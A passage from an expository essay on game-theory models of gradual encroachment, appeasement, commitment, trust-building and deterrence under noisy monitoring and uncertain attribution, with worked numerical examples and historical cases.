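Suppose there are 100 defenders, 75 with limits spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 and 25 with limits between 1.5 and 1.75. The best single demand is 0.625, which 62.5 defenders accept on average, for a total of about 39. Only the 25 tolerant defenders would accept a demand of 1.5, for a total of 37.5. The encroacher therefore starts near 0.625 and would stay there without shocks.

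When shocks are small, the encroacher slowly drives out the least tolerant defenders, and its takings fall. When the lowest remaining limit reaches 0.75, 50 defenders are left and a demand of 0.75 brings in 37.5, no more than a demand of 1.5 would. Soon afterwards the encroacher jumps to about 1.5, and half of the remaining defenders fight at once. It then goes back to small increases. Gieczewski shows that, in general, the encroacher raises its demand slowly where many defenders have similar limits and jumps across the gaps between groups.

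In this model, the encroacher makes tiny demands for years and then an enormous one, even though its aims and strength stay the same. An observer might mistakenly conclude that one of them had changed.

### When escalation stops short of a fight

The shocks matter because the encroacher can't observe them before it makes its demand. Gieczewski notes that Tirole had already examined shocks that the encroacher observes first, and that they hardly change Tirole's result. Uncertainty about the limit also matters, because an encroacher that knows the limit exactly needs to leave only a small margin for a bad shock, and it prefers to do so if the shocks are small enough.

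Defenders who look ahead give the encroacher another reason for restraint. If they expect a harsh demand in round 60, staying is worth less to them in round 10, and some will leave early. Gieczewski finds that if the encroacher can commit to a whole schedule of demands, a fight is still certain in the long run when the encroacher is more patient than the defender, but some defenders stay for ever when they are at least as patient as the encroacher.

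When the defender is less patient than the encroacher, the encroacher can postpone its harshest demands until the defender's early reaction to them hardly matters. With discount factors of 0.95 for the encroacher and 0.9 for the defender, the early reaction to a demand 50 rounds ahead has only (0.9/0.95)⁵⁰, or about 7 per cent, of the weight it would have if both were equally patient.

When an encroacher can't commit itself, defenders may treat a small increase in its demands as a warning of a much larger one, which may deter it from nibbling at all. This can happen even though the lack of commitment might seem to make escalation more likely, since by round 60 nobody can go back and leave in round 10. Suppose that tomorrow the encroacher will be indifferent between a mild demand, which nearly everyone would accept, and a harsh one aimed at a very tolerant group. If even a few of the least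 tolerant defenders leave today, the harsh demand becomes the better choice. A tiny extra demand today therefore signals a harsh one tomorrow, and many defenders leave at once.

This is why a bright line can deter encroachment, as Schelling hoped, even if the defender is reasonable. The line holds only if crossing it signals that much worse demands will follow. It fails if a slightly larger demand today leads to only slightly larger demands later, and it can fail if the defender can't tell a deliberate push from an accident. Gieczewski leaves open whether the game's equilibria are generally smooth enough to make bright lines useless.

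Greater patience doesn't always protect the defender. In a version without commitment that Gieczewski solves exactly, a more patient defender is more willing to accept a bad round because it values the option of staying. The encroacher responds by demanding more. The two effects cancel out, so the chance of a fight in each round stays the same.

Gieczewski also allows the defender to answer an escalation with milder measures, such as sanctions or the expulsion of ambassadors. He models these as a fixed menu of steps that each carry some risk of a fight. The steps can show the encroacher how tough the defender is, but under similar conditions on shocks, patience and commitment, a fight is still certain in the long run.

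He suggests that it would also help if limits varied less from one defender to another, if the defender's preferences were steadier over time, if the encroacher learned enough about the defender's domestic politics to see the shocks coming, and if the encroacher made its own intentions clearer.

More frequent demands also reduce the risk of a fight, at least when the defender is impatient, because an excessive demand then does not last long. In the numerical example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99, which is roughly equivalent to making rounds ten times shorter, cuts the chance of a fight per round from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 80,000. Over the same stretch of time, the risk falls to about an eighth of its earlier level.

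### When a refusal does not end the game

In all the repeated games that end with a fight, the defenders who remain are the most tolerant. Economists first studied the opposite case, in which acceptance ends the game. A seller names a price to a buyer who may be willing to pay a lot or a little, and names another if the buyer refuses. Buyers who value the good highly tend to accept early, so those who remain are the least willing to pay. This tempts the seller to cut the price, and buyers who foresee the cut wait for it.

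Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who couldn't commit to a price would lose nearly all power to overcharge. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a version of this in 1986. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) states the standard result that if offers come fast enough and every buyer values the good at some positive amount, the sale happens almost immediately and the seller earns only the lowest valuation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case with 200 rounds, a discount factor of 0.99 and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller who could commit would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25, while one who couldn't would open at 0.115 and earn 0.058.

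So a player's inability to commit has opposite effects in the two settings. The buyer benefits because the seller, unable to commit to its earlier terms, offers better ones to whoever is left. In Gieczewski's game, whoever is left gets worse terms, so a defender has no better offer to wait for.

In war, the contest can often continue after either a refusal or an agreement. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) models a government, the encroacher, that makes offers to a rebel group. The government can't beat strong rebels, but it has some chance of beating weak ones in each round of fighting. It can commit to a promise for only one round at a time. It would like to make a low offer that only weak rebels accept, but rebels who accept reveal that they are weak, and the government then offers them less.

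Suppose weak rebels survive a round of fighting with probability 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and rebels get 1 in every round they fight. Strong rebels will accept 1 per round for peace. Weak rebels who pose as strong fight one round and then, if they survive, receive 1 in every later round, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.2. If they accept the government's special offer instead, its later offers are worth only 3.2 to them today, so the special offer must be worth about 5 to make up the difference. But strong rebels would take anything above 1 for a round and then return to war, so no offer can separate the two types.

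Fearon shows that this happens whenever the discount factor exceeds 1/(1 + β), where β is a weak group's chance of surviving a round. In the example, the threshold is about 0.56.

The government therefore has to learn by fighting. It makes offers that neither type would accept and watches whether the rebels survive. If it starts out 90 per cent sure that they are weak, it is only 49 per cent sure after they survive ten rounds. Eventually it is pessimistic enough to make an offer that both types accept. Fey and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to the battles, which reveal the rebels' strength regardless of the offers made. Fearon's result also depends on the government having all the bargaining power once it knows the rebels' type. Without that assumption, the game also has equilibria in which peace begins immediately.

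Binding agreements don't necessarily shorten such wars. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) assume that the two sides can sign an enforceable agreement at any time and that either may collapse while fighting. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and each side gets 0.4 of the resource's yield during the war. The encroacher collapses at a rate of 0.1 a year, a weak defender at 0.3, and a strong defender never. A strong defender can expect the equivalent of 0.7 of the resource by fighting to the end, so it won't settle for less. An encroacher that thinks the defender is equally likely to be weak or strong expects 0.44 from fighting, so it won't settle for the remaining 0.3.

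Baliga and Sjöström call this the lemons condition, after the used-car market in which buyers won't pay a good car's price because they may be getting a bad one. When it holds, the expected length of the war stays above a minimum no matter how quickly the two sides can exchange offers, so Coase's conjecture fails. In the example, if neither type settles first, the defender must survive about four and a half years before the encroacher would rather give up 0.7 than fight on. If the defender's only secret were how much it minds fighting, rapid offers would be enough to avoid war, as Powell found in 2004.

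Outside help for the defender can prolong the fighting by making the lemons problem worse. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party should intervene drastically if it intervenes at all. It should try to make weak and strong defenders so alike that the encroacher has no reason to fight to tell them apart.

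## When the defender does not know the encroacher's aims

A defender that misjudges the encroacher's aims may fight over a loss that would have been the last, or keep giving way to a rival that never meant to stop. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) uses Britain in the 1930s as its example. Britain was losing ground to Germany and didn't know how much Germany wanted. Meeting German aims was better than war if those aims were limited, but if they were unlimited, it was better to fight, and to do so early, before Britain grew weaker still.

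The earlier the defender stands firm, the stronger it will be if war comes, but the more likely it is that the war was unnecessary. Powell found that the defender in this position generally makes a series of concessions.

### Why one concession leads to another

An encroacher with limited aims stops demanding more once it has what it wants, while one with unlimited aims continues. The defender grows weaker each round, so the longer it waits, the more a war would harm it.

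Some invented numbers show how the defender reasons. Suppose a slice is worth 10, war now would cost 40, and war a round later would cost 60. If the defender concedes and the encroacher's aims are limited, it loses only the 10. If the aims are unlimited, it loses the 10 and then has to fight at a cost of 60, for a total of 70. When q is the probability of unlimited aims, conceding costs on average

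10(1 − q) + 70q = 10 + 60q.

This is less than 40 as long as q is below one half. The threshold is one half because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The defender loses 30 more from an unnecessary war than from giving up the slice, and 30 more from a delayed war than from an early one.

The defender learns less from a second demand when more encroachers with limited aims would also make one. Suppose q, the probability that the encroacher's aims are unlimited, starts at 0.25. If no encroacher with limited aims wants more than one slice, a second demand proves that the aims are unlimited, and the defender fights. If instead a third of those with limited aims want two slices, a second demand is equally likely to come from either kind of encroacher, and q rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

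War costs 60 in the second round and, we assume, 80 in the third. Conceding again costs 10 + 80q, so the threshold for fighting has also moved, to q = 0.625. When q is 0.5, conceding costs 50, and the defender gives up a second slice. Only an encroacher with unlimited aims would make a third demand, so the defender then goes to war. It loses 100 in total, whereas resisting at the start would have cost 40.

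The defender would regret this, but its policy was sensible at the start. The defender then had a one in two chance of losing 10, a one in four chance of losing 20, and a one in four chance of losing 100. The average loss is 35, which is less than 40.

Because the defender is already weaker, it needs stronger suspicions before it will fight, but expecting further decline would lower that threshold. If it expected war in the third round to reduce its payoff by 120 instead of 80, the threshold in the second round would fall to about 0.42, and it would fight at once.

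### Looking harmless

An encroacher with unlimited aims benefits from acting like one with limited aims. If it demanded everything immediately, the defender would fight while war still cost only 40. If it asks for one slice instead, it gets the slice, and war then costs the defender 60. It may also make no new demands for a while after the first gain. If every encroacher with unlimited aims did that, a round without a new demand would give the defender no evidence about the encroacher's aims, and q would stay at 0.25.

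Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the resulting conventional wisdom that a rising state has such strong reasons to hide hostile aims while weak that nobody should take its cooperation at face value. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a partial remedy. A declining state can make feigning good intentions less rewarding by adopting limited containment, short of war. For example, it might fortify the places a hostile rival would want next. Some hostile rivals would then see little point in waiting and would grab what they could now. If half of them did so, a quiet round would lower q from 0.25 to about 0.14.

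The defender's initial suspicion matters too. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, argue that states generally want only limited territory, because more land would bring them little or would be too hard to absorb and control. Using maps of territorial disputes from 1947 to 2000, they found that the size of a claim had little to do with relative power and didn't change even when relative power shifted dramatically. If many claimants had been hiding larger ambitions until they were strong enough, their claims should have grown with their power. Smaller claims were also more likely to win some concession. These findings are a reason to start with a low q in an ordinary border dispute, although a stated claim may differ from a state's real aims, and the data exclude the 1930s.

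The final war in Powell's problem depends on his premise that a defender would fight if it knew the encroacher's aims were unlimited, unlike the defender in Fearon's full-information game. Where Powell's premise holds, better information can cause a war. In the example, the defender keeps the peace for two rounds only because it isn't sure whether the encroacher's aims are unlimited.

### A probe and then a larger attack

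*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) studies a defender that faces a small probing attack and perhaps a larger one afterwards. The defender is either strong or weak from the beginning and doesn't weaken over time. A strong defender loses little by punishing. A calculating attacker attacks only if it expects to gain. A committed attacker makes the first attack whatever the threat, then tries to stop. Levine and Ohanian call a committed attacker sincere if it manages to stop and hard if it keeps attacking.

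Before the game begins, the defender announces a punishment for each attack. It then learns whether it is strong or weak, and may secretly drop the threat, though doing so lowers its payoff.

Suppose that one attacker in five is committed and that half of the committed attackers manage to stop after the first attack. A calculating attacker would gain 0.5 from the first attack and 1 from the second, so a credible punishment of 1.5 is just enough to deter it, leaving only committed attackers to punish. If the defender punishes the first attack, the probability that it will have to punish is 0.2. If it waits for the second, the probability falls to 0.1, because half of the committed attackers have already stopped. Waiting therefore halves the defender's expected loss from punishing without weakening deterrence.

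This advantage would disappear if the cost of punishing more than doubled between the two attacks, which is the danger Powell emphasises. Levine and Ohanian also assume that the first prize is small compared with the risk of being unable to withdraw. This assumption rules out a calculating attacker that takes a small prize and stops, as an encroacher using salami tactics might.

Whether strong or weak defenders are more likely to appease depends largely on how much a defender loses by going back on its word. Suppose that strong and weak defenders are equally common. A strong defender loses 0.8 for each unit of punishment, and a weak one loses 4. Both types lose 1 from the first attack and 4 from the second.

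If a defender loses 1.3 by dropping the threat, both kinds keep it, since even the weak one expects to lose only 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6 from carrying out the punishment. Both let a probe pass, but calculating attackers believe the threat and never probe. The defender's expected loss is just under 1. Levine and Ohanian conclude that appeasement is a sign of strength here, contrary to the usual view. An attacker can't tell from appeasement whether the defender is strong or weak, because both appease, so the strength lies in the threat to punish a second attack.

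If a defender loses only 0.2 by dropping the threat, a weak defender drops it. Only half of all defenders would then carry out the threat, so a strong one would have to threaten 3 instead of 1.5. Its expected loss from keeping the threat would be 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so it would drop the threat too, and nothing would deter the first attack.

A strong defender can still prevent most second attacks by punishing the probe so heavily that a weak defender wouldn't copy it. A weak defender that passed for strong would avoid a second attack from the 80 per cent of attackers who are calculating, a gain of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A punishment of 0.8 lowers a weak defender's payoff by the same 3.2 and a strong defender's by only 0.64. In this equilibrium, calculating attackers always probe, then try to withdraw if the defender punishes them and attack again if it doesn't. Appeasement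 now reveals weakness, and the defender's expected loss is about 3.5.

The more peaceful outcome depends on when the defender can drop its threat. In the model, it decides before any attack, when it will probably never have to carry the threat out. If it could decide after the second attack, a weak defender would lose 1.5 × 4 = 6 by carrying out the threat, so it would accept the loss of 1.3 instead.

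Levine and Ohanian apply the model to several historical cases. They treat Turkey as a sincere attacker because, after invading Cyprus in 1974, it never attacked Greece or the Greek part of the island. They classify Hitler and Putin as hard attackers because each met little resistance to a first seizure, Hitler in Czechoslovakia and Putin in Crimea, and then launched a much larger attack. On this reading, Chamberlain was right both to give way in 1938 and to declare war over Poland in 1939. They interpret Kosovo as a case in which a strong defender punished the probe, because NATO bombed Serbia and no larger attack followed.

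These readings are weak evidence for the model, since Levine and Ohanian infer each attacker's type from what it did next. Cyprus is a poor fit because Turkish forces landed in July 1974 and launched a second, larger offensive in August. Hitler is an odd example of an attacker that tried to stop and failed. Levine and Ohanian fit the many clashes between Hamas and Israel by assuming that the game restarts with each new set of leaders. They also suggest that Hamas may have misjudged how Israel would respond to the attack of October 2023. They defend Chamberlain without considering whether Britain or Germany gained more strength from the extra year.

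### Starting small

In the cases so far, the encroacher chooses how much to take in each round, but a defender that controls its own exposure can test the other side by risking only a little at first. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes how firms in rich countries give an unfamiliar supplier in a poorer one a trial order to find out whether it can do the job. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of arms treaties. Countries usually disarm in phases because a country that carried out a huge agreement all at once would face disaster if the other side cheated.

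In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) works out how fast the stakes should rise. In each round, the defender chooses the stakes, up to a maximum of 1, and all payoffs are proportional to them. At full stakes, the defender gains 1 if its partner behaves well and loses A if the partner cheats, after which the defender never deals with that partner again. A good partner wants the relationship to last. A bad partner behaves well only to get a better chance to cheat. At full stakes, it loses 1 in each round it behaves well and gains B once when it cheats.

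If the stakes are s now and s′ next round, a bad partner gets Bs by cheating now. By waiting one round, it gets −s + δBs′. It therefore prefers to wait if

s′/s > (B + 1)/(δB).

With δ = 0.9, a bad partner that gains 3 from cheating waits only if the stakes grow by more than 48 per cent a round, while one that gains 25 waits if they grow by more than 16 per cent. If the stakes grow by less than 11 per cent a round, every bad partner cheats immediately.

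Slow growth is a reliable test, but it delays full cooperation with a good partner. The best compromise depends on how the bad partner's gain from cheating compares with the defender's loss. Suppose A is 7 and the partner is equally likely to be good or bad.

If B is 3, the defender starts at about 21 per cent of full stakes and reaches the maximum four rounds later. A bad partner cheats at once, and the defender loses about 1.5 instead of 7. A partner that behaves well in the first round must be good.

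If B is 25, the defender starts at 36 per cent of the maximum stakes and reaches the maximum seven rounds later. A bad partner behaves perfectly for those seven rounds, then cheats as soon as the stakes reach the maximum. Until then, the defender still has only an even chance of having a good partner. It gains anyway, because it gets seven rounds of good treatment before the loss. If its loss from betrayal were greater than 25, the defender would do better to raise the stakes slowly enough to expose a bad partner early.

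In both cases, the stakes rise at exactly the rate that leaves a bad partner indifferent about when to cheat, and Kreps assumes that the partner chooses the time that suits the defender. A slightly slower or faster rise would end this indifference.

Suppose 70 per cent of bad partners gain 3 from cheating and 30 per cent gain 25. The defender does best to start at about 30 per cent of full stakes and reach full stakes five rounds later. The partners with little to gain cheat in the first round. If its partner does not cheat then, the defender can be 77 per cent sure that the partner is good, but it learns nothing more until full stakes, when the remaining bad partners cheat. Kreps finds that the defender does worse against this mixture than against either kind of bad partner alone, because no single schedule of stakes suits both.

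The defender also has to keep to its schedule. When B is 3 and the first round goes well, both sides would like to move to full stakes immediately. But a bad partner that expects this will behave well in the first round and cheat in the second. Kreps suggests that an employer who deals with many workers might stick to its schedule to protect its reputation. He also sketches equilibria without such a commitment, which are worse for the defender. In these, bad partners cheat at random times, so trust grows gradually along with the stakes.

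Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) studies partners who are both unsure of each other and finds that they can start small even under a strict test that rules out plans they would want to renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* examines the best equilibria without that test. In these equilibria, partners quickly reveal whether they are good or bad, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

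Starting small is less useful against the kind of encroacher Powell had in mind. In Kreps's model, a defender that has been cheated can walk away and lose nothing more, but Powell's defender can't, because its rival keeps growing stronger and will return with new demands.

### When fighting makes peace harder

In Fearon's model of war against rebels, the government eventually offers peace because of what it learns by fighting. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) adds a shift in power to this kind of uncertainty and finds that learning can prolong a war. Its commitment problem comes from a change in the balance of power between periods, whereas the one Fey and colleagues studied comes from the temptation to reopen a deal.

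The defender's earlier choice shows how this can happen, with different numbers. Suppose a state at war would lose 30 by fighting on. It would lose 10 by settling if its opponent will remain manageable, and 70 if the opponent will grow too strong, so it prefers to settle as long as it thinks the chance of the opponent growing too strong is below one third. Its initial estimate is one in four. Then the opponent survives an offensive that would have broken half of the manageable opponents, and the estimate rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4. The state now prefers to fight on. If the balance of power were not about to change, the same news might have persuaded it to offer better terms.

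Wolford and colleagues find that wars involving both uncertainty and shifting power can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. A state's war aims also grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future. They expect the patterns from models with only one of these factors to appear only when the other is absent. If one side is growing stronger, a mediator could therefore be wrong to assume that a long war must be close to a settlement because both sides have had time to learn each other's strength.

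## When the defender cannot see clearly what was taken

So far the defender has always known how much it was losing. Under imperfect monitoring, it sees only a noisy signal of its losses. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, call this misperception. They distinguish it from mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, such as its hidden limit or aims. Their third term, misunderstanding, means that a player doesn't know what its adversary has seen or how much its adversary trusts it.

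### One grab, seen through noise

In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, the players know each other's preferences, so there is misperception but no mistrust. The encroacher takes an amount x. The defender sees a noisy signal, s, of x and then accepts the loss or fights. Wolitzky measures each player's payoff relative to what it would get by fighting, and sets the surplus, the total that the two save by not fighting, at 1. In the earlier example, a fight was worth 0.4 of the prize to each player, so the surplus was 0.2 of the prize. An encroacher that claimed the whole surplus would hold 0.6 of the prize, which was the defender's limit. A claim of x = 1 therefore takes the defender to its limit. The encroacher can take more than 1, but a defender that knew this would fight.

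If the defender saw x perfectly, the encroacher would take 1 and the defender would accept. With a noisy signal, the encroacher still takes 1, but the defender sometimes has to fight, because the encroacher would take as much as it physically could if it were sure the defender would accept.

In equilibrium, the encroacher takes exactly 1. The defender then gets nothing whether it accepts or fights, so it is willing to accept after low signals and fight after high ones, and the risk of a fight stops the encroacher from taking more. If the encroacher were certain to take less, say 0.8, the defender would dismiss any high signal as noise and always accept, so the encroacher would take more. If the encroacher were certain to take more than 1, the defender would always fight.

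### How noise determines the risk of a fight

Let s* be the highest signal that the defender accepts, and F(s*|x) the chance that the signal is no higher than s* when the encroacher takes x. The encroacher's average gain is x F(s*|x). If it takes slightly more than 1, it gains the extra amount whenever the defender accepts, but it is also slightly more likely to lose the whole claim. For 1 to be its best choice, the two effects must cancel:

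F(s*|1) + Fₓ(s*|1) = 0,

where Fₓ is the rate at which the chance of acceptance changes as the claim grows, a negative number.

Suppose the signal equals the true claim plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation θ. Write z = (s* − 1)/θ for the distance between the cutoff and the true claim, measured in standard deviations. Let g(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z, and G(z) the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the chance that the defender accepts. The condition then becomes

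θ = g(z) / G(z).

For θ = 0.1, the solution is z ≈ 1.69, where g is about 0.0955 and G about 0.955. The defender therefore accepts 95.5 per cent of the time and fights the other 4.5 per cent. For θ = 0.5, the solution is z ≈ 0.52, where g is about 0.349 and G about 0.698, so the defender fights 30 per cent of the time.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest signal accepted | Chance of a fight |
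|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 62% |

In the last row, the defender fights over some claims that appear to be well within its limit.

With θ = 0.1, an encroacher that took 0.9 would almost never provoke a fight but would gain only 0.897 on average, compared with 0.955 if it took 1. If it took 1.1, the defender would fight a quarter of the time and the average gain would fall to 0.83.

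Oddly, the defender fights after a high signal even though it knows that the encroacher has taken exactly 1 and that the signal must be noise. It does this because it loses nothing by fighting. Wolitzky defends this equilibrium by supposing that the signal itself matters slightly to the defender. For example, a factory's emissions in its first month may partly determine its emissions in the second. The defender then strictly prefers to fight after high signals, and the game has a single equilibrium, close to the one above. But if the small change is instead that the defender's willingness to accept varies at random, the only equilibrium without randomised claims has the encroacher taking the maximum. The original game also always has an equilibrium in which the encroacher takes too much and the defender always fights. The figures in the table are therefore the lowest risks of a fight that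 the one-round game allows.

### Who gains from a clearer view

With θ = 0.1, the encroacher gains 0.955 on average and the defender gains nothing. Both would be better off if the encroacher took 0.99 and the defender always accepted. The encroacher can't bring this about by announcing a modest claim, because it would make the same announcement whatever it took. A large enough visible payment can work. If the most the encroacher could take is 1.3, it can take that and pay the defender 0.3. The defender is then no worse off than after a fight, and it accepts whatever signal it sees.

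In the one-round game, the encroacher suffers the whole loss from the noise and should want the defender to see clearly. But real encroachers often hide what they have taken. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a state that reveals its weapons becomes more vulnerable if war breaks out anyway, and that its rival may still doubt whether it has revealed everything.

Wolitzky also studies a game in which the players take turns making claims until one of them accepts. Each player benefits when the other sees its claims clearly and when it sees the other's claims poorly. With θ = 1 for both players and a discount factor of 0.9, they accept fewer than 10 per cent of claims, compared with 38 per cent in the one-round game.

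When the defender can't see clearly what was taken, making claims more often doesn't remove the risk of a fight, because every new claim comes with new noise. More frequent claims can remove that risk when the uncertainty is instead the encroacher's, about the defender's limit.

### A tripwire that both sides can see

When the game repeats and both players see the signal, the defender can keep part of the surplus. The strategy resembles what Schelling called a trip wire or a plate-glass window. An example using Wolitzky's formulas shows how it works, with θ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99:

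- The encroacher takes 0.5 in every round.
- The defender accepts if the signal is 0.8 or less, and fights for that round if it is higher.
- After such a fight, there is a 47 per cent chance that the players fight in every later round. A random draw that both can see decides this.
- If the defender ever accepts a signal above 0.8, they fight in every later round.

Noise alone sets off the tripwire about once in 740 rounds. If the encroacher took 0.6 in one round, the chance of setting it off in that round would rise to 1 in 44. The encroacher would gain 0.1 but lose about 0.48 on average, because it would risk a peace worth 47 to it in total.

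The defender must also have a reason to fight when the wire is tripped, since it knows that noise was the cause. Accepting would give it 0.5 in that round and nothing afterwards, while fighting keeps a 53 per cent chance of continued peace, which is worth about 24 to it. Wolitzky quotes Schelling as saying that the United States has to defend California because the Soviets would otherwise stop believing that it would defend Oregon or Florida.

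Under this rule each player gets about 47 in total, compared with 50 from an equal split without fights. Repeating the one-round equilibrium would give the encroacher about 95 and the defender nothing. Wolitzky proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any division in this way with hardly any loss. The punishment can also be temporary. In the example, a 64-round fight would deter the encroacher as well as a 47 per cent chance of an endless one.

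Besides patience, the method requires that a slightly larger claim make a very high signal much more likely, as it does when the noise is normally distributed. Otherwise the players can't set a signal threshold that noise alone would rarely cross but a larger grab often would.

### When only the defender sees the signal

If the encroacher can't see the signal, the rule in the example no longer works. Suppose the defender sees a signal of 0.85. It knows this is noise, and it can accept the loss without the encroacher learning that the signal crossed the line. The defender therefore always accepts, and an encroacher that expects this takes more.

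Wolitzky shows that the encroacher then claims the whole surplus in every equilibrium of a large class, except in rounds when the defender would fight regardless of the signal. In this class, the encroacher bases its choices only on when the defender accepted or fought in the past, and the defender bases its choices on that record and the current signal. Fights can still be rare. With a tripwire at 1.3, noise sets off a fight only once in 740 rounds, but the encroacher gets about 97 in total and the defender gets nothing.

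The defender might do better with strategies that use signals it saw privately in earlier rounds. Wolitzky sketches one, but it fails if the signal even slightly affects the defender's payoff. It is an open question whether more robust ones exist.

A defender may gain more by publishing a rough measurement than by keeping a precise one secret. Wolitzky gives the example of firms and governments that hide that they have been hacked, because admitting it would force them to decide how to respond. They could deter more attacks by committing in advance to publish what they find.

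### Claims that only grow and fights that never end

Wolitzky finds that tripwires can achieve the same results even if an encroacher using salami tactics cannot give back what it has taken, or if the first fight ends the relationship. When a fight is permanent, the defender lets every signal pass, and the players start fighting with some probability after a signal crosses the line. A patient defender can still keep a share of the surplus if both sides see the signal, but it still gets nothing if it alone sees the signal.

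If fights are permanent, one is certain to begin eventually in every equilibrium, no matter who sees the signals. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the encroacher can take up to 2 in each round. If such grabs led to a fight less than 9 per cent of the time, the encroacher could keep taking 2 and expect to gain more than the entire surplus, which is impossible in equilibrium. The defender must therefore remain willing to fight. Because any claim can produce any signal, it will sometimes fight over a moderate claim too. The risk in each round may be tiny, but it can't shrink toward zero over time, so a fight is certain to happen eventually.

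In the equal-sharing example, a permanent fight would begin about once in 1,500 rounds. Gieczewski's game with small shocks also ends in a fight, but the encroacher keeps raising its demand, whereas in Wolitzky's game it may take the same amount every round until the fight begins.

### Hidden build-ups and mistaken strikes

Sometimes the defender can't tell whether the other side has taken anything, as with the hidden military build-ups that Debs and Monteiro study. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms. A defender that can't see those decisions may attack a state that isn't arming.

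Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a simpler game with the same basic logic. Suppose that a state can arm in secret. Arming always produces an alarming sign, but so does innocent behaviour one time in ten. The payoffs are:

| | Defender does nothing | Defender strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State does not arm | state 1, defender 1 | state −1, defender 0 |
| State arms | state 2, defender −1 | state 0, defender 0 |

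If the state never armed, the defender would dismiss every sign of arming as a false alarm, and the state would then want to arm. If it always armed, the defender would always strike, and the state would do better not to arm. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides act unpredictably. The state arms one time in eleven, which makes a sign equally likely to be true or false. The defender strikes after five out of nine signs, which leaves the state indifferent about arming. Among 110 such states, 10 would arm and another 10 would set off false alarms, so half of the defender's strikes would hit states that had not armed.

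More noise makes both sides more aggressive. If innocent behaviour looked alarming one time in five, the state would arm one time in six and the defender would strike after 63 per cent of alarming signs. Harsher punishment would not reduce arming in this game. The defender would strike less often, because fewer strikes would be enough to deter the state. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this result extreme and expect harsher punishment to reduce offences somewhat in practice.

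Reducing the defender's loss from a mistaken strike has a mixed effect. If striking an innocent state gave the defender a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, the defender would be willing to strike on weaker evidence. The state would arm only one time in 21, but two-thirds of the strikes would hit innocent states.

### When there are several suspects

A defender may also be unsure who attacked it. This is a particular problem with cyberattacks, the main example in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for stealing data from military networks, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran made a different error when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged its centrifuges for more than a year. It blamed the damage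 on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" models a defender facing several possible attackers, one of which may get an opportunity to attack. The defender sees a noisy signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible, and it wants to retaliate only against the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more too. "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," Alexander Wolitzky, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News. For example, if the defender always blames Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack without fear of retaliation.

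Better detection can make matters worse. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. At first, Israel attacks on four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Another third of the Saudi attacks look Israeli, and Iran correctly identifies the rest. It retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It is 76 per cent sure after an attack that looks Israeli and certain after one that looks Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases.

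Now suppose that Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is then more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. As a result, more of the attacks that look Israeli are really Saudi. Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for such an attack drops to 62 per cent, so it stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

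Even strictly better evidence about a single attacker can lead to more attacks. Suppose the attacker gains one-third from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender retaliates only if it is at least half sure that an attack took place. A suspicious sign appears after three-quarters of attacks, and one-quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The defender then discovers code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. Retaliating only in those cases would give the attacker an average loss of a quarter, which is too small to deter it. But a suspicious sign without the code is now weaker evidence, because it is only twice as likely after an attack as without one, rather than three times as likely. The attacker now attacks a third of the time, which is just often enough to make the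 defender willing to retaliate on the weaker sign.

The better evidence does harm here because the defender decides whether to retaliate after the event. If it could commit in advance, then before discovering the code it could deter every attack by retaliating after two-thirds of suspicious signs. Once it had discovered the code, it would need to retaliate after only a third of the signs without the code. With no attacks, every sign would be a false alarm, so the discovery would halve mistaken retaliation, from one period in six to one in twelve.

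Baliga and colleagues find that commitment reduces attacks in general, although the best policy may be to retaliate less after the most ambiguous signals. They advise aiming the extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, and these may not be the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can also send noisy signals of its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, these signals deter an attacker.

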